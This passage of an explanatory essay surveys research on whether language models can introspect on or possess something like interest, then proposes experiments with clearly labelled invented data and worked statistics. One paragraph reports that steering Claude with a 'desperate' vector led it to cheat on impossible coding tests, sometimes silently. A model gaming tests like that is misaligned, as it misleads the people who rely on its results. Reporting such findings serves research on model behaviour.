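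In Lindsey's experiment, something unusual happens only in the trials with an injection. To separate injections from other unusual events, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but the researchers left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two of the open models that had passed Lindsey's version, often reported injections in these trials. When the models could choose between an injection, a manipulation of the prompt, and neither, Llama performed near chance and usually chose the injection, while Qwen mostly chose neither.

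The best case for a second-order representation comes from a circuit in Google's Gemma3-27B, described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Some components, called evidence carriers, respond to injected vectors and suppress other components, called gates, that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different vectors activate different evidence carriers but affect many of the same gates. The researchers also tested pairs of opposite vectors made from concepts the model was good at detecting. The model detected both vectors in 23 percent of these pairs, which couldn't happen if detection depended only on how far a vector pointed in a single "yes" direction. The model therefore seems to evaluate its activations in a fairly complex way before it answers.

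Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also report that their Qwen model retained some information about *which* concept they had injected, even after they removed the vector. They asked it to pick the concept by number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to say "death" or "truth" would not have been enough to produce the right answer. A model that confuses a prompt with an injection may still have self-knowledge, just as someone can know that she has a tune in her head without knowing whether it came from the radio. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could genuinely monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

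The best argument for mere sensitivity to irregularity is that it explains most of these results with fewer assumptions. A detector of odd activity would respond to many different vectors and to strange prompts. The model would then have to guess the concept, which fits its guesses of "apple". The circuit in Gemma could be such a detector, and Lindsey lists anomaly detection among the possible mechanisms. The concept information that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found may have persisted without the model representing it as a fact about itself, and they acknowledge this limit.

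This second account seems more likely for the open models. The question is less settled for Lindsey's Claude models, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test. Either way, sensitivity to irregularity would be a poor basis for reporting food for thought. A model relying on it could report food for thought when it reads a page of random numbers in a recipe, just as a reward for surprise favours a television showing static. The model could also miss the mirror question, which isn't out of place in a conversation about mirrors.

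### Asking a model how interested it is

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) directly tested reports of interest, along with reports of wellbeing, focus and impulsivity, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction that separated its activations when it was told to act bored from those when it was told to act interested. They used this direction as a probe to score how interested the model's activity looked. In 100 ten-turn conversations, they compared this score with the model's own rating of its interest from 0 to 9. They asked for each rating in a separate branch of the conversation, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

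Over the ten turns, the average rating of interest went up while the average probe score went down. Across all four states, even where the probe score before the question had a reliable positive relation to the rating, it explained only 2 percent of the variation in the rating. The score after the question, when the model was about to answer, explained nearly 14 percent. Asking for a rating also changed the state that the rating was meant to report, typically moving the probe score by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved the score just as far.

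The ratings were related to the models' activity. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32, so a model's rating of its interest could reflect wellbeing or focus. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's.

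These probes could also be flawed, because they came from models acting bored or interested, and testers most want to exclude role play. However, Martorell and Bianchi checked that the directions changed the models' behaviour as intended. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in their tests, which didn't include the largest current models.

### What training does to the reports

Developers have already affected what these models report through training, usually unintentionally. Macar and colleagues examined versions of the open model OLMo from successive stages of training. The early versions claimed to detect injections whether or not there were any. The model began to tell the difference only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one people prefer. Training on the preferred replies alone didn't have this effect. Some training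 also suppresses reports. When the researchers removed from Gemma the direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 percent, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0 to 7 percent.

Ordinary training can also teach a model facts about itself, which it can then report without observing its current state. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a Qwen model that learned to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. It could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although its training included no such questions. These answers may be accurate and even depend on the model's weights, but the model could have stored them when it learned the habit. Similarly, a model trained to pursue physics questions might learn to say that physics interests it without checking its state during any conversation.

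Hahami and colleagues trained models to report injections directly. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained the model to give that sentence's number, repeating this with other concepts and layers. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 10 percent, which is chance, to 61 percent. The researchers also see some transfer to an untrained task, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy on that task rose from 30 to 52 percent, but chance is 50 percent. At the best settings, accuracy reached 100 percent.

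How training affects the value of a model's reports depends on what the training rewards. The invented figures below show how often a model might report interest in a question.

| Training | If the state is present | If the state is absent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Rewarded for replies that people like | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Rewarded for denying any interest | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
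| Rewarded for correctly reporting states the experimenter has set | 80% | 4% | 20 |

Training a model on known states can make its reports more useful. However, it weakens those reports as evidence that the model could already monitor itself, because the training may have built a new mechanism for this one task. The benefit also may not extend to other states. In Hahami and colleagues' study, the smallest model reached only 15 percent on real concepts after training on injections of random noise. Researchers should therefore record results before any such training and test the trained model on kinds of state that the training left out.

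### Checking a report of interest against a known state

The following procedure combines the safeguards from these experiments. It starts with a candidate vector for interest, perhaps obtained the way others have obtained vectors for emotions.

1. Write five short passages of similar length and difficulty, each of which raises a question. One could be about mirrors and another about why the moon looks larger near the horizon.
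2. Check what the vector does without asking for a report. Add it while the model processes one passage, remove it, and let the model spend a limited number of tokens on any of the five questions. If the model doesn't choose that passage more often than usual, the vector hasn't created the kind of interest that matters here.
3. In a fresh conversation, add the vector to one passage at random and remove it before asking anything. Record the activations at this point, since the question may change them.
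4. Ask which passage interests the model most, and have it answer immediately with a number. Add the vector to each passage equally often and shuffle their order, so that a liking for mirrors or for the number 1 can't produce a good score.
5. Repeat the test with no vector, with a random vector of the same size, and with a vector for something irrelevant, such as bread. Then tell the model in the prompt that one passage fascinates it, while adding the interest vector to another.
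6. Ask other questions in separate copies of the conversation, such as which passage would interest the user most and which is the longest.

With five passages, a model that guessed would be right in about 20 of 100 trials, and would be right in 28 or more only about 3 percent of the time. A high score could have several explanations, which the other steps help to distinguish.

| Result | Likely explanation |
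|---|---|
| The model names the passage with the interest vector, but not one with a random or bread vector | The report depends on something specific to the interest vector |
| It names whichever passage received a vector | It is sensitive to irregularity |
| It names the passage that the prompt calls fascinating, even when the vector is elsewhere | It takes its answer from the text |
| It names the same passage for itself and for the user | The vector marks the passage as interesting in general, and attention may simply find the passage that best matches the word "interest" |
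| It spends its tokens on the passage with the vector but names another | It has the state but doesn't report it accurately |

If the model passes, the researcher can remove all the vectors and ask the same question about unaltered passages. She can then compare the model's answers with how other copies that were never asked the question use their tokens.

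## Looking for interest in a model's internal activity

Checking a model's reports of interest requires a vector for interest. Making one is fairly easy, but it is harder to tell whether it is related to what the model itself pursues, because the vector may only reflect what the model knows about interested people.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

A researcher could try to make a concept vector for interest by contrasting 500 stories in which someone becomes absorbed in a question with 500 in which someone deals with a question and forgets it. But the vector may represent some other difference between the two sets. If most of the absorbed characters are scientists, for example, it could represent laboratories. She therefore has to check that it still distinguishes absorption from indifference in new material of a different kind, such as letters and cookery columns.

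The next step is to see whether changing the activity changes the model's behaviour. Besides adding the vector, she can remove whatever the activations already contain of it:

activations without the concept = a − (a · v) v

Here *a* is the list of activations, *v* is the vector scaled to length 1, and *a* · *v* is the score for how strongly the concept is present. After the subtraction, that score is zero.

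If adding the vector makes the model write about fascination, this shows only that the model represents interest. It has to do that anyway to plausibly continue a story about, for example, a girl who can't stop thinking about the moon. Language models presumably represent hunger and fatigue too, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) note in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, but nobody concludes that the models get hungry or tired.

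A more telling test would present questions without mentioning how interesting they are. If the vector's activity on such a question predicts what the model does with it, and changing that activity changes what the model does, then the representation plays a part in the model's own choices.

### The emotion-concepts study

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic carried out most of these steps for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compiled a varied list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate" and "smug". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. That makes about 205,000 stories. The instructions prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

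The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on neutral dialogues, found the directions in which its activations varied most, and removed those directions from every vector.

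The published list of 171 concepts includes "bored" but neither "curious" nor "interested", although *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, mentions curiosity as one of them. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, the words closest in meaning to these fell into different groups. "Stimulated" and "eager" were in a group of joyful emotions, "puzzled" and "mystified" were in one dominated by fear, and "reflective" was in one with despair and shame. "Bored" was with "sleepy" and "worn out", so reversing the boredom vector might produce something more like energy than interest.

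To validate the vectors, the researchers ran them over large collections of ordinary documents and confirmed that each was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also wrote prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog had died that morning. In another test, they changed only the dose in a message from a user who said he felt great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. An interest vector should pass a similar test, and be more active for a coin that lands heads 20 times out of 20 than for one that lands heads 11 times out of 20.

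### What the vectors did to preferences

For the preference test, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active on highly rated activities (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector on those with low ratings (−0.74).

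They then added a vector while the model read half the activities. The blissful vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77 percent with the blissful vector and 15 percent with the hostile one. Across 35 vectors, those more closely associated with preference in the first test also had larger effects when added (r = 0.85).

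Some of the ratings look like signs of food for thought. Engaging with a paradox that can't be resolved scored 2238 and learning about entirely new topics scored 2038, while working on something "genuinely boring" scored 1159. But Claude only said which activity it preferred and never worked on a paradox, so it may just have given the answer that suits its character.

Bliss doesn't explain the difference either. The blissful vector was nearly six times as active on the boring work as on the paradox (0.023 against 0.004), even though the model much preferred the paradox. Across all the vectors, however, the pleasantness of an emotion was strongly correlated with how its vector related to preference (r = 0.76). A test of interest therefore has to distinguish interest from pleasantness.

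Adding a vector can also change a preference by making the model misread the options. With the blissful vector at a moderate strength, Claude described defrauding elderly people of their savings as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the preference test, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212-point rise may therefore come from misreading the activities.

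Other experiments examined the model's behavior as well as its stated preferences. The researchers gave it programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. It cheated about 5 percent of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70 percent when they added it at the same strength. In one transcript with the vector added, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. An interest vector might similarly change what a model pursues without making it write "how fascinating".

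### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues say Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion influence its behaviour much as emotions influence a person's. They don't claim it feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats their results as evidence of emotion *concepts*, not of complete artificial emotions.

The same emotion vector is active whether the emotion is the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's. The researchers found different directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but these directions changed little when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They couldn't rule out that their method had missed representations specific to the assistant. An interest vector that is active while Claude reads a user's excited message about mirrors may therefore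 represent only the user's interest.

The activity is also brief. These vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a longer-lasting signal by training a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The classifier was right 39 percent of the time when the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers didn't trust it.

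A model may not need a lasting signal, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens. When a text mentioned a person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. Similarly, a person who thinks about mirrors on Monday and again on Thursday probably hasn't been thinking about them the whole time. So for food for thought, it might be enough if the interest vector became active again when the model had a free choice, and if this led the model back to the question.

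*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* objects that Claude's emotion representations influence its output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way an animal's emotions do. A test for interest should look for changes like these, because someone with food for thought attends to one question at the expense of others, spends longer on it and wants to continue.

### Keeping an idea available

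An idea also has to remain available if a model is to think about it later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic measured which words a model is ready to say, including words it never writes. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the estimate over 1,000 texts:

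J = average of [change in final activations, now or later / small change in activations at this layer]

Multiplying the current activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out words that the model could use in a wide range of contexts. The J-space is the activity that a small number of these words can account for.

Lindsey's experiment with aquariums showed that a model could keep a word active while copying a sentence, but not that it could use the word. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in deeper layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the text. For another prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", and when the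 researchers replaced it with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such replacements produced the expected new answer to 70 percent of two-step questions like this one.

Two further experiments show that a model can keep an idea for later use. In one, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", the line's final word. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had also influenced the word before it. In the other, they added the vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model didn't write the word until the point in its reply where it had to name an injected thought.

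The J-space holds very little at once, typically about 25 active word vectors. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and when a list changed from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared within a few words. The mirror question would probably drop out similarly once a conversation moved on to train times.

The model could return to the question only by retrieving it from earlier in the context. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are particularly good at passing on J-space content. When the researchers disabled the 1 percent of heads most specialised for this, the rate at which the model reported injected concepts fell from 54 to 9 percent. The model therefore has a mechanism for retrieving an idea, but in these experiments an instruction or task always prompted it to use the idea,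 so the study doesn't show whether a model would return to one unprompted.

The lens would also be poorly suited to finding interest, because it works best for concepts that a single token can name, and "food for thought" isn't one of them. If it showed "mirror" and "interesting" together, that wouldn't establish that the model found the mirror interesting. Some processing also bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Interest might similarly influence what a model does without the model being able to report it. Finding interest in the J-space also wouldn't settle whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, notes that the study doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

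### Making an interest vector

Neither study tested whether a vector for interest predicts and changes what a model goes on thinking about, but together they provide most of the methods needed to do so. The test would need a new vector, because Martorell and Bianchi's vector for interest came from models that were told to act bored or interested.

As in the emotion study, the researcher can start with stories, here about characters who are either absorbed in a question or indifferent to it. Half of the absorbed characters should enjoy their question and half should find it maddening. The questions should be equally hard in both sets of stories, and no story should contain words such as "interesting", "curious" or "fascinated".

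She then removes whatever traces of difficulty and positive tone remain. Contrasting hard questions with easy ones gives a difficulty vector *d*, and contrasting cheerful texts with gloomy ones gives a tone vector *t*. If *d* and *t* have a length of 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cleaned interest vector is

v − (v · d) d − (v · t) t

If *d* and *t* aren't at right angles, she first removes the part of *t* that points along *d* and rescales the rest to a length of 1. Suppose the activations consisted of only three numbers, the first measuring difficulty and the second tone. An original interest vector of (0.8, 0.5, 0.33) would become (0, 0, 0.33), which has about 11 percent of the original squared length. If the original vector affected the model's choices but the cleaned one, scaled up to the same length, did not, then the apparent effect of interest came from difficulty and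 cheerful tone.

This procedure can miss some of the model's representation of difficulty, because a single direction may not capture all of it. It can also remove part of the representation of interest, since people may find a puzzle interesting partly because it is hard. As a second check, the researcher should therefore compare questions matched in difficulty and tone. This matters especially because the reasoning models that rated mathematics problems hardly distinguished interest from difficulty.

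The vector must also work on material unlike the stories. It should be more active on the mirror question than on a question about opening hours, even when nobody in the text reacts to either. It should also be low on a page of random numbers, at least once the model has processed enough of the page to detect a pattern if there were one, because a vector that stays high there may represent surprise instead of interest.

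### Testing what the vector does

The researcher first measures the vector's activity while the model reads each question, without changing anything. In fresh copies of the model, which never receive a question about interest, she then records three things:

- how many tokens the model spends on each question when it has a limited number for all of them
- which question it chooses when it can continue with only one
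- which question it goes back to after an unrelated task, with its earlier work still in the context but no reminder.

Every copy should receive the same token allowance, described in the same words, because a shortage of tokens can itself affect the model's internal activity. In one coding session that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens.

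In the second stage, she adds the cleaned vector while the model reads one question and stops before the model makes a choice. In other runs, she removes the vector while the model reads the question it usually prefers. For comparison, she does the same with a random vector, the blissful vector and the difficulty vector, all at the same strength. Separate copies of the model should summarise each question while the vector is present. If a summary is wrong, the vector is too strong, because the model may be choosing a question it has misunderstood.

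As a further test, a researcher could divide the interest vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with concept vectors. In their experiments, the inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance. But when a model had to think of something and name it, swapping in the inside part of another concept's vector brought that concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part. If the inside part of the interest vector changed only what the model said about its interests, while the outside part changed which questions it pursued, the model's statements about its interests would be a poor guide to the questions it pursues.

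| Test | If the model has the capacity | If it only represents the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Read a question that nobody in the text reacts to | The vector's activity predicts time spent, choice and return, even among questions matched for difficulty and tone | The activity may predict how people would rate the question, but not what the model does with it |
| Read about a man enthralled by a bus timetable | The vector may be active, but the model doesn't take up the timetable unless something in it repays thought | The vector is active because the man is interested, and this has no bearing on the model's later choices |
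| Add the vector to a dull question | The model chooses the question more often, spends longer on it and comes back to it | The model calls the question fascinating, but treats it as before |
| Remove the vector from the usual favourite | The model leaves the question sooner or chooses another | The model uses fewer words like "intriguing", but still chooses the question |
| Let the model work until its predictions stop improving | The activity falls, and the model moves on | The activity depends on whether the text still describes the question as interesting |

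The results could also be mixed if adding the vector changes the model's choices but its ordinary activity doesn't predict them. Electrically stimulating part of a rat's brain can make the rat eat when it is full, so its eating doesn't show that it was hungry. Similarly, if adding the vector made a model spend time on random numbers, that wouldn't be evidence that the model lacks the capacity. The unaltered activity matters more for deciding whether the model can tell which questions are worth thinking about.

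The researcher should also repeat the tests with different characters in the prompt, such as the curious scientist and the bored clerk, in case the vector's activity predicts the model's choices for only one of them.

If the vector failed every test, the model could still have the capacity, because it might represent interest in a form that no single direction captures. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open a similar possibility for lasting emotions. The result would be easier to interpret if the vector failed only the test of return. With the vector added, the model might spend longer on a question and choose it over others, but never go back to it after the unrelated task. The researcher could then add the vector again when the model has a free choice, without mentioning the question. If the model now went back to the question, it would have had an interest it could use, but nothing to reactivate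 it.

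## A complete experiment, worked through with numbers

A single behavioural experiment can cover all five marks. Nobody has run the one described here, and its design and data are invented for illustration. It records only what a model does, so researchers could also use it on models whose internal activity they can't inspect.

### The passages

The researcher writes 40 pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair are about the same puzzle, but one leaves it open and the other settles it. In one pair, an apprentice in a sweet shop has to break a slab of toffee into its 24 squares, snapping one piece at a time along a line. He looks for the quickest order, trying long strips first, then halves, then single corners, but he always needs 23 snaps. The open passage ends with one more failed attempt. The settled passage instead ends by explaining that every snap turns one piece into two, so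 getting from 1 piece to 24 takes 23 snaps in any order.

The researcher gives both passages the same length and tone, and neither calls the puzzle surprising or fascinating. To match their difficulty, she checks that people do equally well on simple comprehension questions about each passage, and that a model uses about the same number of tokens to answer either set.

Each pair also has five held-out questions, which the model doesn't see until it has finished thinking. One is how many snaps it takes to break up three slabs of ten squares each (27). Another is whether the apprentice could save time by stacking two pieces and snapping them together (he could). A model that remembers only the number 23 will get these wrong.

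The toffee puzzle is too famous to use, since a current model would recognise it immediately. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers not to reuse well-known test items word for word, and to test several versions with different wording but the same meaning. In a pilot, the model should get about half of the held-out questions right when it answers immediately, and clearly more after 2,000 tokens of thought. Otherwise it has nothing to gain by thinking about the puzzle.

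### One run, step by step

1. The model reads one passage and answers a simple question about it. It has a folder in which it can write notes at any time.
2. It does three unrelated jobs, such as sorting a list of addresses. The software then clears the context window but keeps the notes.
3. The model receives 4,000 tokens. It can trade them for points on a set task, a spelling test, at 100 tokens a point, or use them for anything else. The prompt doesn't mention the passage. The notes are in the folder, in shuffled order, and the model sees them only if it opens them.
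4. A copy of the model answers the held-out questions. The original never sees them, so they can't remind it of the puzzle.
5. The original does another unrelated job, the software clears the context again, and the model receives another 4,000 tokens.

The researcher runs each passage five times, giving 200 runs with open passages and 200 with settled ones. She leaves the sampling temperature at its normal setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it to reduce noise, because this can change a model's average behaviour and increase the differences between questions. A model that returns to a puzzle in 30 percent of runs at the normal temperature might never return to it at a temperature of zero.

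| Mark | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|
| Return | The share of runs in which the model uses at least 100 tokens on the passage's puzzle in step 3 |
| Selection | The difference in return between open and settled passages |
| Cost | The points the model gives up, and whether it still returns when the price is four times as high |
| Gain | Correct answers to the held-out questions, compared with a copy that did something else |
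| Satiation | The fall in tokens used on the same puzzle from step 3 to step 5 |

Thinking about the puzzle counts wherever it appears, including in the model's chain of thought. The people who decide whether a text is about the puzzle shouldn't know which passage the model read. If a second model makes these decisions, people should check a sample of them, in line with the advice on automated scoring in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a checklist for benchmark designers.

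The model gives something up by thinking about toffee only if it wants the points. To check this, the researcher gives it nothing to read beforehand in some runs. If it trades nearly all of its tokens for points in these runs, it probably wants them. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, where entering a room could also mean giving something up, had ten sessions per condition for each model. That may be enough when a model makes many choices in one session, but this experiment gets only one yes or no from each run. With ten runs per condition, even a difference of 30 percentage points could easily be chance.

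Measuring gain requires a more careful comparison, because runs in which the model returned to the puzzle may differ in other ways from runs in which it didn't. For example, the model may have taken better notes in the runs where it returned. So the researcher saves the model's state at the start of step 3, which can't be done with a person. Whenever the original returns to the puzzle, she restarts a copy from that state and makes it spend the same number of tokens on spelling. The original and the copy then see the passage again and answer the held-out questions immediately.

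She also repeats every run with stored memory off, deleting the notes before step 3. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest the same comparison for checking whether an agent has retained what it learned. Without its notes, the model can write about toffee only by coincidence, so these runs show how often that happens. To test a model that has no folder, she can leave the passage in the context window instead of clearing it.

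| Invented result | Open | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model returned, with memory on | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Runs in which it returned, with memory off | 2 of 200 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Average tokens used when it returned | 1,500 | 400 |
| Runs in which it returned at four times the price | 36 of 200 (18%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Held-out questions right, out of five: after thinking, and in the copy | 3.2 and 2.6 | – |
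| Tokens per run on the puzzle, over all 200 runs: first round, then second | 450, then 120 | 60, then 20 |

In a typical return to an open puzzle, the model gave up 15 of the 40 available points. Its interest then fell by almost three-quarters in the second round. To check whether it was losing interest in everything, the researcher had other copies read a new open passage just before that round. These copies used 440 tokens per run on the new puzzle, about as many as the originals had used on the first. The fall was therefore specific to the puzzle the model had already thought about.

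### Rival explanations and their controls

A model could return to open passages more often for several reasons that have little to do with food for thought. Each predicts a different result in some further set of 200 runs.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result expected if the rival is right | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human talk | Label the settled passages as fascinating | The model returns to them about as often as to open ones | 17% |
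| Obedience | Remove any invitation to reflect | The model stops returning | 27% for open passages, 14% for settled ones |
| Leftover surprise | Use scrambled text that is equally hard to predict | The model returns to it about as often as to open passages | 4% |
| Difficulty | Match the pairs, then compare the harder and easier halves of the open passages | Most of the returns are to the harder half | 31% and 29% |

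A model that imitates human talk may go back to whatever somebody has called fascinating. To test for this, the control adds a sentence before each settled passage saying that readers found it fascinating. There is good reason to expect such sentences to matter. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o, choose between two tasks and do the one they chose. They put the same sentence before a task whatever its topic. Promising $1,000 for completing the task made models choose it more often, and saying that their effort would make no real difference made them strongly avoid it. The models also tended to choose tasks for which they had rated their motivation higher in separate sessions. A match between a model's ratings and its choices therefore doesn't rule out the influence of a label, because a label can affect both.

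Obedience is harder to rule out. The main prompt allows the model to use its tokens for anything, and a model could take this as a hint to do something thoughtful, as the models in Szeider's study may have done when their prompt told them to explore. The control prompt leaves out the permission and gives only the number of tokens and the exchange rate. If the model stopped returning under the control prompt, it might have been following the hint before, or it might now think that it isn't allowed to use the tokens on anything else. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could give the permission at the start of the session, before the model has read anything it could connect with the permission.

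For the surprise control, she measures each passage's average prediction error per token. Scrambled ordinary prose is far harder to predict than an open passage, so she starts with very predictable text and replaces words until its average matches the open passage's. The new words should come from many different texts. If she only shuffled one text, a model could try to put it back in order, which would be a good reason to return to it.

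Difficulty needs its own check because reasoning models' ratings of interest nearly matched their ratings of difficulty in Mishra and colleagues' study. Matching the passages can't make each pair equally difficult, since an unanswered question is in one sense always harder than an answered one. Comparing the harder half of the open passages with the easier half helps, because if difficulty were attracting the model, the harder half should attract it more.

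### The statistics

The model returned to 30 percent of the open passages and 15 percent of the settled ones, a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error indicates how much such a number would typically vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment. Miller gives this formula for a rate *p* in *n* independent runs:

standard error of a rate = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For the open passages it gives √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032, and for the settled ones √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.025. The chance errors in the two rates sometimes add up and sometimes cancel out, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than their sum:

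√(0.032² + 0.025²) = 0.041

This calculation treats all 200 runs in an arm as independent, but five of them share each passage. If the toffee puzzle happens to be catchy, the model will probably return to it in most of its five runs, and the fifth run will tell the researcher less than the first did. The within-passage correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation that comes from differences between passages, from 0 if the passage makes no difference to 1 if all five runs always agree. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula from survey research, due to Leslie Kish, for how much the correlation increases the variance:

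design effect = 1 + (runs per passage − 1) × correlation

With five runs per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by a factor of √1.8, or about 1.34, from 0.041 to 0.055. The 200 runs in each arm give as much information as about 111 independent runs.

If the researcher repeated the experiment many times, the measured difference would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval is therefore

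0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.055 = 0.04 to 0.26

The open passages probably do bring the model back more often, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 points.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the researcher should replace it with the value from her own data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which names models mention in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between repeated runs of the same prompt. With 20 runs per prompt, its 2,400 runs gave only as much information as 407 independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark when models rated the same item repeatedly. At those correlations, ten ratings of an item give less information than two independent ratings.

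| Within-passage correlation | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.041 | 7 to 23 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.055 | 4 to 26 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.071 | 1 to 29 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.084 | −2 to 32 |

Above a correlation of about 0.62, the interval includes zero, and the same 60 and 30 returns no longer show a clear difference.

Running the same passages more times helps surprisingly little. If the researcher can do 800 runs per arm and runs of the same passage have a correlation of 0.2, 20 runs of each of 40 passages give as much information as 167 independent runs, while 5 runs of each of 160 passages give as much as 444. With 40 passages, she could never get the equivalent of more than 200 independent runs, however many times she ran each one.

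She can get a more precise estimate from the same runs by analyzing the results in pairs. If the model returns to the settled toffee passage more often than to other settled passages, it probably returns to the open toffee passage more often too. Subtracting one return rate from the other within each pair removes this shared effect. Under Miller's formula for paired results, a correlation of 0.3 between the two rates would reduce the standard error from 0.055 to 0.046 and narrow the interval to about 6 to 24 points. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for analyses with paired items and repeated runs.

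Forty pairs are also few for these formulas, which rely on averages following a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. A sign-flip test doesn't rely on a bell curve. The researcher subtracts the settled return rate from the open one in each pair, which leaves 40 numbers. If it made no difference whether a passage settled its puzzle, each number would be as likely to be positive as negative. So a computer flips the signs at random 10,000 times and counts how often the average is 15 points or more. If this happens in only 50 of the 10,000 trials, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

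The control for labels shows why she should calculate an interval for every comparison she relies on. The label raised the return rate for settled passages only from 15 to 17 percent, but the interval for this rise runs from −8 to 12 points, so she can't say that labels have no effect. It is more useful to compare unlabelled open passages, at 30 percent, with labelled settled ones, at 17 percent. The interval for this difference runs from 2 to 24 points, so the label probably doesn't account for all of it.

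Gain can be measured only in the 60 runs that returned, so this estimate uses fewer runs. Suppose the differences between the originals and their copies, which averaged 0.6 questions, have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is then 1.5 / √60 = 0.19. If the 60 returns came from 25 passages, an average of 2.4 per passage, the design effect is 1 + 1.4 × 0.2 = 1.28. This raises the standard error to 0.22, so the interval is roughly 0.2 to 1.0 questions out of five.

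Before running the experiment, the researcher should also work out how large a difference it could miss. She has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 15 percentage points here. If the true rates were 20 and 15 percent, she would have only about a 16 percent chance of detecting the difference, so failing to detect one would be weak evidence that none exists. She would need about 325 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small.

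### What each pattern would mean

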